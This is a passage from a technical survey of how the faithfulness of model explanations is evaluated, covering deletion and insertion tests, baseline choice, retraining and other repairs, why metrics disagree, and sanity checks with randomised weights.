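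With the wrapper, the model's predictions and explanations on real reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness of the attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best real method had scored 0.38 without it. A dishonest developer might build such a wrapper to pass an audit. The experiment also matters for models built honestly, because it shows that a model's behavior on real text places almost no limit on its comprehensiveness score.

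### What can "absent" mean?

| Feature | Common ways to make it absent | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel | Black, grey, the average colour, noise, a blur, or a realistic patch painted by another model | The model treats the patch as an object, or recovers the missing content from it |
| Word | Delete it, or put in a placeholder | The remaining text is ungrammatical, or means something else |
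| Table column | The column's average, a value from another row, or a value that fits the other columns | The new row could never occur, or the other columns give the information back |

Petsiuk and colleagues used different baselines for their two tests. They started insertion from a heavily blurred picture, which has no sharp edges that might look like a balloon. They used constant grey for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring would remove too little.

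Words are easy to remove from sentences, as Jain and colleagues write, but removing one can change what the sentence means. Deleting "not" from "I did not enjoy this film" produces a natural sentence with the opposite meaning. The change in score then shows how the model responds to the opposite claim, rather than what it would do with no information about that word. Sridhar and colleagues instead replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS", which has no meaning of its own, but it also rarely appears in real documents.

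Suppose two columns of a table hold readings from two thermometers that always agree, each recorded as a difference from its average. The model's score is the sum of the two readings, so if both are 2, the score is 4. If the tester replaces the second reading with its average, 0, the score falls to 2, but the thermometers now disagree, which never happens in the data. If the tester instead fills in the value implied by the first reading, the row is realistic, but that value is 2, so the score doesn't change.

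### One network, eleven baselines

In *Back to the Baseline* (manuscript dated June 2024, posted December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They used more than 15 methods to compute attributions for one ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, on over 2,000 photographs. They scored the methods by deletion, then repeated the scoring with other baselines. The study used 11 baselines in all, including plain colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and pictures with part of their frequency content scrambled. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one baseline to another, so a researcher could pick a baseline that favours a particular method.

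Picard and colleagues show that the best method can change with the baseline even for a linear model. A case with two features shows why. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w = (-3, -1)$, and let the input be $x = (-1, -5)$. The score is $3 + 5 = 8$. Setting $x_1$ to zero removes 3 from the score, and setting $x_2$ to zero removes 5. Now suppose the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of setting it to zero. The noise averages 0.5, so the mean drop is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ for $x_2$.

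| Replacement | Mean drop from $x_1$ | Mean drop from $x_2$ | Deletion score, $x_1$ first | Deletion score, $x_2$ first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set to zero | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Add noise | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 6.75 |

Lower is better, so the zero baseline favours ranking $x_2$ first and the noise favours ranking $x_1$ first. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros both give attributions of 3 and 5, and win the first comparison. The gradient, with sizes 3 and 1, wins the second. (The published proof for the noise case has a sign slip. Positive noise lowers the score only through negative weights, so the best order starts with the most negative weight. Here, both weights are negative and the size of the gradient gives that order.)

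Both pairs of attributions are accurate. One measures how much each feature contributes compared with zero, and the other measures how strongly the score responds when a feature changes. The tester decides which pair to test by choosing a baseline, usually without saying so.

Insertion rankings were much more stable across baselines. Picard and colleagues also measured how far each altered picture was from its nearest training example, using the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures that were out-of-distribution by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from pictures close to the training data. The difference makes sense, because deletion starts from a real photograph and insertion from an artificial one. Picard and colleagues think that insertion gives the best score to whichever attribution gets the picture out of its unnatural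 state in the fewest steps, almost regardless of the baseline. If so, the stable rankings are little evidence of faithfulness and little reason to prefer insertion. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, had already preferred deletion because it stays closer to the original image.

Picard and colleagues tested an earlier remedy, subtracting one score from the other, with 10 baselines and 12 methods, but the ranking of the methods still depended on the baseline. They also compared how well each baseline removes information and how close it keeps the picture to the training data. Among the common baselines, those that removed more information also produced pictures less like the training data. In several cases, the network even gave a confident label to a picture containing only the baseline, which the testers regarded as empty.

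Researchers still use these tests routinely, though often with a warning. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) uses deletion and insertion to evaluate a new heatmap method, but acknowledges that they are imperfect because the model has never seen inputs altered in this way. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter (2026) treats removal scores as one source of evidence among several, and as conditional on the baseline, the regions and the order of replacement. That seems about right for the test in its original form. Researchers have also tried to repair it in four main ways.

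### Retraining the model on the altered inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed the best-known fix, *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR). They compute an attribution for every training and test image and replace the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels it ranks highest with the average colour. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered images, so flat patches are a normal part of the data. If these networks do worse than networks trained with randomly chosen pixels missing, the attribution has identified informative pixels.

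The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information, and the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the useful ones were left to remove.

On photographs, the popular methods of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image did far better.

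The main objection to ROAR is that it scores new networks, while the attributions describe the old one. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. The result is harder to interpret if accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose a table has two identical columns, A and B, and the original model uses only A. A faithful attribution assigns all the importance to A. When ROAR removes A, the new model learns to use B and accuracy doesn't change, so the correct attribution scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues expect to detect such cases by removing more and more features until accuracy drops sharply. That shows that the data contained a duplicate, but not which copy the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

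Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurred heatmaps often got better ROAR scores on three image datasets, even though blurring doesn't use the model and so cannot add information about it. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing the heatmaps from its own method raised their scores to those of Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth. This is probably because neighbouring pixels have similar colours. When scattered pixels are removed using a detailed heatmap, a new network can learn to fill the gaps from the pixels next to them, but it can't do this when a whole region is missing. In the same experiment, accuracy under Integrated Gradients didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone, though this may have more to do with photographs than with Integrated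 Gradients.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at 5 levels of removal on 3 datasets and trained 5 networks for each combination, or 1,350 in all. Because of this computation, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* runs ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights instead of starting again. A fine-tuned network should resemble the original more than one trained from scratch does, but it is still a different network. To avoid testing a different network, developers would have to train the model they deploy to accept missing input.

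### Replacing features with something realistic

The second repair makes the replacement pixels look more natural and leaves the model unchanged. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill the removed areas with plausible content. The method steers this content towards the classifier's second-ranked label, so that the tester can check for a specific change. The generator can't draw some classes properly, fills isolated pixels poorly, and often adds another object when more than half the picture is missing. The test therefore removes pixels in patches and stops at 50% of the picture.

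Picard and colleagues raise a more basic objection, using a well-known example in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow. When the tester removes it, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The score barely changes, so the heatmap seems wrong. They also show two very different sets of removed pixels, one random and one structured, for which the generator produced nearly the same picture, so the two attributions would get similar deletion scores. As in the thermometer example, a replacement that fits its surroundings can restore the evidence that the tester wanted to remove.

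Testers have more control when they generate the images themselves. *ConEx* (2026) supplements deletion and insertion with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. The tester can remove a whole beak or wing from these birds without leaving a hole, which isn't possible with an ordinary photograph.

Some researchers avoid removing features. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, gave a multilingual model the same sentence in English and in another language, and checked whether matching words got similar attributions. Both sentences are natural, so the out-of-distribution problem doesn't arise. However, the test measures whether attributions are consistent, not whether they reflect what the model used. An attribution method that always favoured nouns, whatever the model did, could score well. The results also depended heavily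 on how Zaman and Belinkov combined the many numbers for each word into one. The average correlation for one gradient-based method was 0.72 with one way of combining them and 0.06 with another.

Nielsen and colleagues stay close to the original image by adding a faint copy of the attribution map to it. They count the map as more faithful if accuracy falls faster. The plain gradient did best, as they had expected. But for a small enough change, the gradient is by definition the direction in which the score moves fastest, so this test favours gradients for much the same reason that noise did in the linear example. It is a reasonable test of a claim about small changes, but it can't show whether the model would still perform well without a feature.

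### Fitting the baseline, or the output, to the model

If networks find evidence in black and grey, perhaps each network needs its own idea of an empty picture. Picard and colleagues construct one by searching for an image $x^*$ that produces as little activity as possible in the layer just before the output:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \|h(x)\|^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of values in that layer. When they are all zero, the final layer receives no information from the picture. The search keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in real photographs, so that the picture has some of the texture of a natural image. This baseline removed more information than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data.

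The repair has weaknesses too. The search may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Different networks also get very different baselines, which makes their scores hard to compare. And most images in a removal test are mixtures, with the baseline in some places and the original photograph in others. The search makes the complete baseline image empty for the network, but a piece of that image might still add something when the rest of the picture shows a dog.

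Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's output instead. Their method, MCal, takes the list of class scores $z$ that the model gives to a masked input and transforms it:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

They choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the original input as often as possible. The model doesn't change, and with two classes there are only six numbers to fit. Across eight medical datasets of scans, text and tables, this correction often worked as well as repairs that need much more computation, including retraining, and sometimes worked better. This suggests that a good part of the bias is a simple shift towards certain classes.

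A linear correction that undoes a tilt can't restore a distinction the model has lost. If masking makes the model give the same scores to healthy and diseased scans, no choice of $W$ and $b$ will separate them. Sridhar and colleagues also use sufficiency to show that explanations improve after the correction, but sufficiency is itself a removal test, so this is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

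### Using models that can skip missing patches

Jain and colleagues found a way to remove some features without replacing them. A convolutional network slides its filters over the whole picture, so it needs a value at every position. A *vision transformer* instead cuts the picture into patches, labels each with its position, and processes them as a set. A tester can therefore remove a patch by leaving it out of the set.

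With half the patches gone, the transformer's labels stayed spread evenly over the classes instead of concentrating in the maze and crossword classes. When a label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. In the removal test with four attributions, the transformer's own LIME explanation now did best, the explanation for its twin came second, and the random one changed few labels. Retraining the transformer on incomplete pictures made little difference, so a tester can skip that step and examine the original model.

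This repair has the fewest drawbacks, but it works only for whole patches and only for models that can accept an incomplete set of them. Testers also don't always use it. The network that switched from "tumour" to "healthy" in the study by Sridhar and colleagues was a vision transformer too, but they blacked out the patches instead of dropping them. The model still wasn't trained on incomplete sets of patches, although the results suggest that it handles them well.

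Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show what the choice means in a medical setting. They tested seven attribution methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, and replaced patches in four ways. Black and white meant values outside the normal range of the scans, and a third option used the lowest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the selected patches inside the network, with much the same effect as leaving them out. The deletion scores for some of the methods were as follows, with lower scores better:

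| Ranking | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the model lost confidence so quickly under any ranking that the best method barely beat a random ranking, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The same heatmaps clearly beat the random ranking when the test used attention masking instead. A hospital that had tested only with black patches might have concluded that all its heatmaps were meaningless.

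Poolpol and colleagues stress that the rankings depend on the replacement, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places in all four columns, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. Jain and colleagues had earlier found that a transformer still gives sensible labels when patches are missing, which is a better reason to trust the last column than its wider gap over random rankings. That gap doesn't by itself prove that attention masking is the more valid test, and this model was right about only 57% of the scans.

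## Why do the tests disagree with one another?

Consider a model with three features and the score

$$s(x) = 0.6\,\min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1) + 0.4\,x_3$$

At the input $(1, 1, 1)$ the score is 1. The first term works like the two-sensor alarm, since either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough for the full 0.6. Suppose one explanation of this output names only $x_1$, another names only $x_3$, and a tester scores both by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with 0 as the baseline.

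| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\{x_1\}$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| $\{x_3\}$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

$\{x_1\}$ is the better explanation by sufficiency, and $\{x_3\}$ is better by comprehensiveness. The tests disagree because $x_1$ alone supports more of the score than $x_3$ alone, but the model requires $x_3$, and not $x_1$, to produce its score. Neither measurement error nor unnatural-looking images cause the disagreement.

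A third common metric, which Shanklin and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Yeh and colleagues, is called *infidelity* and applies to attributions rather than lists of features. It is the average squared gap that Wang and colleagues measured on graphs, between the fall in the score that the attributions predict by addition and the actual fall, so lower is better. The definition doesn't fix which changes to the input the tester should average over, and in this example that choice decides the winner:

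| Attribution | Removing one feature at a time | Removing two | Removing all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0.4), from occlusion | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.1), chosen to fit pairs | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), from Integrated Gradients or Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Each attribution scores perfectly in one column. The feature $x_3$ is the most or least important of the three, depending on whether the tester removes features one at a time or in pairs.

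### How much real metrics disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed the distinction between validity and reliability from psychological testing. A test is valid if it measures what it should, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Without ground truth, they couldn't check whether faithfulness metrics were valid, but they could check whether the metrics were reliable, which a valid metric has to be.

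They applied four attribution methods, and an edge detector for comparison, to one convolutional network that was 86% accurate on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. In each of 10,000 test pictures, they changed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with the most relevant, and averaged the fall in the network's score. For a second metric, they started with the least relevant pixels, so a smaller fall was better. For a third, they changed single pixels and correlated each fall with the pixel's attribution.

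Krippendorff's $\alpha$ measures how consistently a metric ranks the methods from picture to picture. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 when the edge detector was excluded. A low $\alpha$ may not mean there is a flaw in the metric, because one attribution method might work better on frogs and another on ships. Either way, a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its heatmap for the next picture will be good.

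The order of removal mattered even more. When Tomsett and colleagues changed the least relevant pixels first, the methods ranked in the reverse of the order they got from changing the most relevant first, and the edge detector, which does not use the network at all, was among the best. They attribute this partly to how the pixels were replaced. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of one colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network could use.

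The scores for individual heatmaps also conflict. SHAP heatmaps that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. The falls under the two orders had a correlation of 0.77, and a large fall is good in one test but bad in the other. The falls probably correlate because some pictures are easy to disturb, whichever pixels change. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network, so they present all these results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

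Later benchmarks covered many more networks. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics on photographs and film reviews, using more than ten models. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) each came first on at least one of five metrics. Random attributions were scored on four of those metrics, and all three methods beat them on every one, though Grad-CAM did so only narrowly on one (0.628 against 0.599). Those four metrics therefore distinguished real attributions from noise. But across all models and methods, infidelity was almost uncorrelated (-0.056) with the fall in the model's output when the most relevant features were removed first.

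Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran a larger comparison called LATEC. They applied 17 attribution methods to flat images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. With nine datasets, three types of network for each kind of data, and 20 metrics, they had 7,560 combinations and 378,000 scores. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness. These are some of the ranks on images, where 1 is the best of 17:

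| Metric | Occlusion | LIME | LRP attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel flipping | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Region perturbation | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Deletion | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| Insertion | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| ROAD | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Infidelity | 14 | 16 | 6 |

The metrics mostly agree that LIME does badly on images, but some rank LRP attention, a method for transformers, as the best available and others rank it nearly the worst. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks were closer together than random ranks would be. Occlusion's ranks on the faithfulness metrics never passed this test. When the metrics for stability and simplicity were also included, the ranks of occlusion and three other methods passed in only about 27% of cases. Each test used so few ranks that a failure is weak evidence that they are random. The metrics agreed in a large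 majority of cases for three methods, including Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines.

The metrics seem to disagree consistently rather than because of noise. The amount of disagreement was about the same for every type of network and every dataset, and the methods' ranks on each metric usually carried over from one dataset to another.

The tests disagree partly because some metrics resemble the methods they score. Region perturbation replaces patches of the picture, which is also how occlusion computes its attributions, and occlusion ranks third by that metric. It drops to sixteenth under pixel flipping, which replaces much finer sets of pixels. Occlusion was also certain to score best in the first column of the infidelity table, because its attributions are defined as the drops in output from removing one feature at a time.

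### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin and colleagues give a general account of how metrics differ. A metric has to specify three things:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- an assessment rule, which determines what counts as a good response from the model
- an aggregation rule, which combines the results into one number

Infidelity compares the model's output on the original input with its outputs on altered inputs chosen by the tester. For each altered input, it squares the gap between the change in output predicted from the explanation and the actual change, then averages the results. Comprehensiveness makes only one comparison, removing the features named in the explanation and measuring how much the model's score falls.

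In the infidelity table only the comparisons changed, but the other two choices can matter just as much. *Faithfulness correlation* replaces random sets of features and correlates the fall in the model's score with the sum of each set's attributions. In the three-feature model, with one feature removed at a time, the attributions (0, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0, 4) both get a correlation of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale, but their infidelities are 0 and 4.32. The difference matters to anyone who uses attributions to predict how far a score will fall, but not to someone who only wants a ranking.

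Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form and sorted them into three families. Two of them, PGI and PGU, come from *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for attribution methods. PGI adds noise to the highest-ranked features and measures how much the prediction changes, and PGU does the same with the other features.

| Family | What the explanation claims | Metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
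| Correspondence | The attributions predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the named features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | The named features keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it alone | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

The area over the perturbation curve is the averaged fall that Tomsett and colleagues measured. ROAR doesn't fit the framework because it retrains the model, and the framework assumes a fixed one.

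The tests might disagree for any of three reasons. Researchers might have different concepts of faithfulness, so that one wants an explanation to match the model's internal computation and another wants it to match only the outputs. They might share a concept but define its details differently. Or they might agree on exactly what to measure but use tests that make different errors.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second possibility. All eight metrics evaluate an explanation using the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. But accuracy is a property of claims, and the same explanation can be read as making different ones. The list $\{x_1\}$ is accurate as a claim about what is enough to produce most of the score, but inaccurate as a claim about what the score depends on. They conclude that faithfulness is an *incompletely specified* requirement. It requires comparing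 the explanation with the model's behaviour, but doesn't specify what the explanation claims, which alternatives the claim covers or how strictly it must hold. On this view, no single metric is correct, and a tester can only choose one that fits a particular use.

### Or are some of the metrics just poor instruments?

The third possibility also has supporters. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) treats metrics as estimators and sets out to identify the reliable ones. If this view is right, disagreement is a sign that some metrics are bad, and researchers should find and stop using them.

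Shanklin and colleagues reply that their framework reproduces each metric's ranking exactly, so the metrics differ in what they measure rather than in how well they measure it. This argument seems too quick, because any biased instrument can be described as an exact measure of something else. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos heavy exactly measures weight plus five kilos, but it is still biased as a measure of weight. Reproducing a metric's ranking therefore can't show that the metric is unbiased. Their other argument, that an explanation doesn't by itself determine what it claims, is much stronger. The three-feature model supports it, because both metrics are exact there and each measures something worth knowing.

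The LATEC results fit the instrument view better than the division into three families would suggest. If metrics disagreed mainly because they test different claims, those in the same family should rank methods similarly. But insertion and deletion, which belong to different families, were positively correlated, while deletion and ROAD were negatively correlated. ROAD should belong to the same family as deletion, since both remove the top features and measure how much worse the model performs, and its designers meant it to repair metrics of that kind. Both are meant to show what the model does without certain pixels, but they remove those pixels differently (ROAD fills them with noisy blends of their neighbours), and at least one of them does so badly.

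Klein and colleagues also describe a metric that fails outright. Confusingly also called sufficiency, it checks whether pictures with similar heatmaps get the same label. A sample of 50 or 100 pictures from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet almost never contains enough pictures with the same label for this to work, so the metric would fail whichever claim it was used to test.

A tester can often separate the two kinds of disagreement by writing down the claim before choosing the metric. If the claim is that the score depends on $x_1$, sufficiency is the wrong metric, even if computed precisely. If the claim is that a network would lose confidence without the information in some region, deletion is the right kind of test, but it works poorly when the black patches used to cover the region look like objects. Baselines are harder to classify because, as Shanklin and colleagues accept, the choice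 of replacement may count as part of the claim in one setting and as a source of measurement error in another.

### What the credit case settles

Shanklin and colleagues applied their approach to the Wells Fargo procedure for credit notices, which compares a rejected applicant with an approved profile and gives the reasons with the largest Shapley values. They proved that, for notices of a fixed length, the procedure produces the same ranking as a version of faithfulness correlation. The bank's procedure therefore contains a faithfulness metric, and one can ask what justifies the choices made in designing it.

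They find good support for one of them, the approved profile. The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a very favourable one, at the 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. This can change the reasons. Suppose high utilization adds 3 to an applicant's risk score and a short credit history adds 2:

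| Profile | Utilization adds | Credit history adds | Applicant's shortfalls | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very favourable | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 and 1 | Utilization |
| Barely approved | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 and 0.8 | Credit history |

The regulator gives two example methods. One supports their choice, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the rules allow a profile near the line but don't require one.

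The case doesn't settle how to treat interactions. Dividing a joint effect between factors avoids counting it twice, but it kept the two most useful corrections off the notice for the applicant with four weaknesses. Shanklin and colleagues find reasons for and against dividing it, and nothing in the setting that decides the question. They also leave the assessment and aggregation rules for later work. The case therefore examines one of the three choices in the metric and settles about half of it. That still reduces the number of options and gives an auditor a specific question to ask the bank.

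### Scoring explanations on real data only

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, start from the other end and propose three principles that any metric for explanations of single predictions should satisfy:

1. The metric should not always prefer the same explanation when the input changes.
2. It should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
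3. It should not change when the model's behaviour changes only on unrealistic inputs.

Some benchmarks for tabular data break the first two principles because they treat a linear model's weights as the correct explanation for every input and compare only signs and rankings. They would give any explanation the same score for a model with weights (0.99, 0.01) as for one with weights (0.99, 0.98), although the second feature hardly matters in the former model and matters almost as much as the first feature in the latter. PGI and PGU break the third principle because they add noise to the input and so test the model on rows that may never occur.

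Rawal and colleagues' metric, AXE, measures how well an explanation's top few features predict the model's output across a dataset of real rows. If the model's decisions can be recovered from glucose and body mass index alone, an explanation that ranks those two highest scores well. The researchers use AXE to detect *fairwashing*, where an explanation shows a protected attribute such as sex as unimportant even though it determined the decision. LIME and SHAP query the model on synthetic points, so a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates on real applicants' data but not on synthetic data. AXE is harder to fool in this way because it never runs the model on artificial inputs.

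The third principle has a drawback, however. If the model uses only the first of the two thermometers that always agree, the second still predicts its output equally well on real data, so AXE can't score the correct explanation above the wrong one. No metric that follows the third principle can, because telling the thermometers apart requires inputs where they disagree, and those never occur. This is a serious problem for an auditor when a postcode closely tracks a protected attribute. In the terms Shanklin and colleagues use, AXE tests a fourth kind of claim, about which features are informative about the model's decisions. That may be the right claim to test for someone who wants to predict those decisions, but testing it doesn't settle the disagreement among the other metrics.

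### Do higher scores mean more helpful explanations?

Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods. Only one in seven of the papers included a study with users, so most researchers rely on metrics without knowing whether a better score helps anyone.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps from one of six methods. They then guessed the model's predictions for seven new pictures without heatmaps. A method's *utility* is its group's accuracy divided by that of a group that never saw heatmaps, combined over the three rounds. Where prior knowledge might help participants identify the right answer, Colin and colleagues made sure the model was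 wrong on half of the pictures, so that participants couldn't predict the model well just by giving the right answer.

The results depended on the task. Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34 for a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, while plain gradients reached only 1.06. By the last round, participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps guessed 84.1% of that model's predictions correctly, compared with 62.9% for those who saw no heatmaps. Plain gradients were among the best methods for a model that identified leaves, with a utility of 1.13. No method helped for a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

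Colin and colleagues then compared the methods' utility with their faithfulness, as measured by deletion, and found a weak and possibly negative relationship. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores.

Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that a helpful explanation need not be faithful, and this looks like evidence that a faithful one need not be helpful. It isn't conclusive, since there were only six methods per task and deletion is a questionable measure of faithfulness. Faithful heatmaps may help people, and deletion may have failed to identify them. But even a perfectly faithful heatmap might not have helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A heatmap can show that the network used the ears, but not whether it used their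 shape, size or colour.

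## Can the tests themselves be tested on models whose workings are known?

Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores didn't match how much heatmaps helped people. They couldn't rule out that deletion had favoured the wrong heatmaps, because nobody knew what information their networks used. Researchers can partly solve this problem by altering or building a model so that they know something about its workings in advance. They then check whether attribution methods and faithfulness metrics agree with what they know.

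| What the researchers change | What they then know |
| --- | --- |
| They replace the weights with random numbers | The model has lost what it learned, so its explanations should change |
| They alter the training data so that only a planted cue predicts the label | An accurate model must be using the cue |
| They cut some of the connections | Inputs behind the cut can't affect the output |
| They set every weight by hand | Each step of the calculation |
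| They change one fact that a language model relies on | Which of two explanations fits the changed fact |

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. For a large network trained on ImageNet this took 17 steps, and they recomputed the heatmap after each one. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. It could only guess the labels of new pictures. A heatmap that looks the same after either change can't show what the original network learned. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps don't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

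The gradient and Grad-CAM changed a lot. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the input, did not change even when every weight was random. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, that factor is the picture, so random gradients produce a noisy copy of it.

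Passing this test is necessary for any method that claims to explain what a model learned, but it isn't sufficient. For example, a method could use the model's weights only to seed a random number generator, then fill a heatmap with random numbers. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different heatmap, so the method would pass even though its heatmaps explain nothing.

### How much of the result comes from the test?

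The first objection was to how similarity was measured. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported that trained and random networks give similar explanations in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper that preceded the full study. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note on that paper that, for Integrated Gradients, the similarity came from dropping the signs of the attributions and from counting black pixels. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of a typical picture is black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives those pixels zero attribution for every network.

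Black pixels can make two networks' scores look more alike than they are. If eight pixels in a ten-pixel picture are black, both networks give those eight a score of zero. Even if the networks rank the other two pixels in opposite orders, the rank correlation between their scores is 0.975. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation they measured fell to about 0.4. Multiplying two lists of random numbers by the same image of a digit gives about the same correlation. When they kept the scores' signs, the correlation fell to zero. The full study then reported results with and without signs. Which result matters depends on the use, because someone looking at an unsigned heatmap can mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

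Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome also depends on the task. An MNIST image shows only a digit. A trained network's heatmap should highlight that digit, and a random network's may well do the same, so similar maps are not evidence against the method that made them.

They therefore designed tasks for which the right heatmaps would differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit pictures, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for random networks.

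So Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. The evidence is example maps rather than averages, and it doesn't show that Guided Backprop responds the same way on ordinary photographs with one object in the middle, so people who use it on such photographs still have reason to worry. But Yona and Greenfeld seem right to conclude, more broadly, that a carefully designed version of the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

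The type of data matters too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) applied Integrated Gradients to a BERT language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Here the explanations did change when the weights were randomised, and their typical similarity to the originals fell close to zero. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the researchers add up the attributions over this list to get one score per word. Positive and negative values cancel in the sum, so multiplying by the input does not leave the visible outline that it leaves with a photograph.

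### Why a faithful heatmap might not change much

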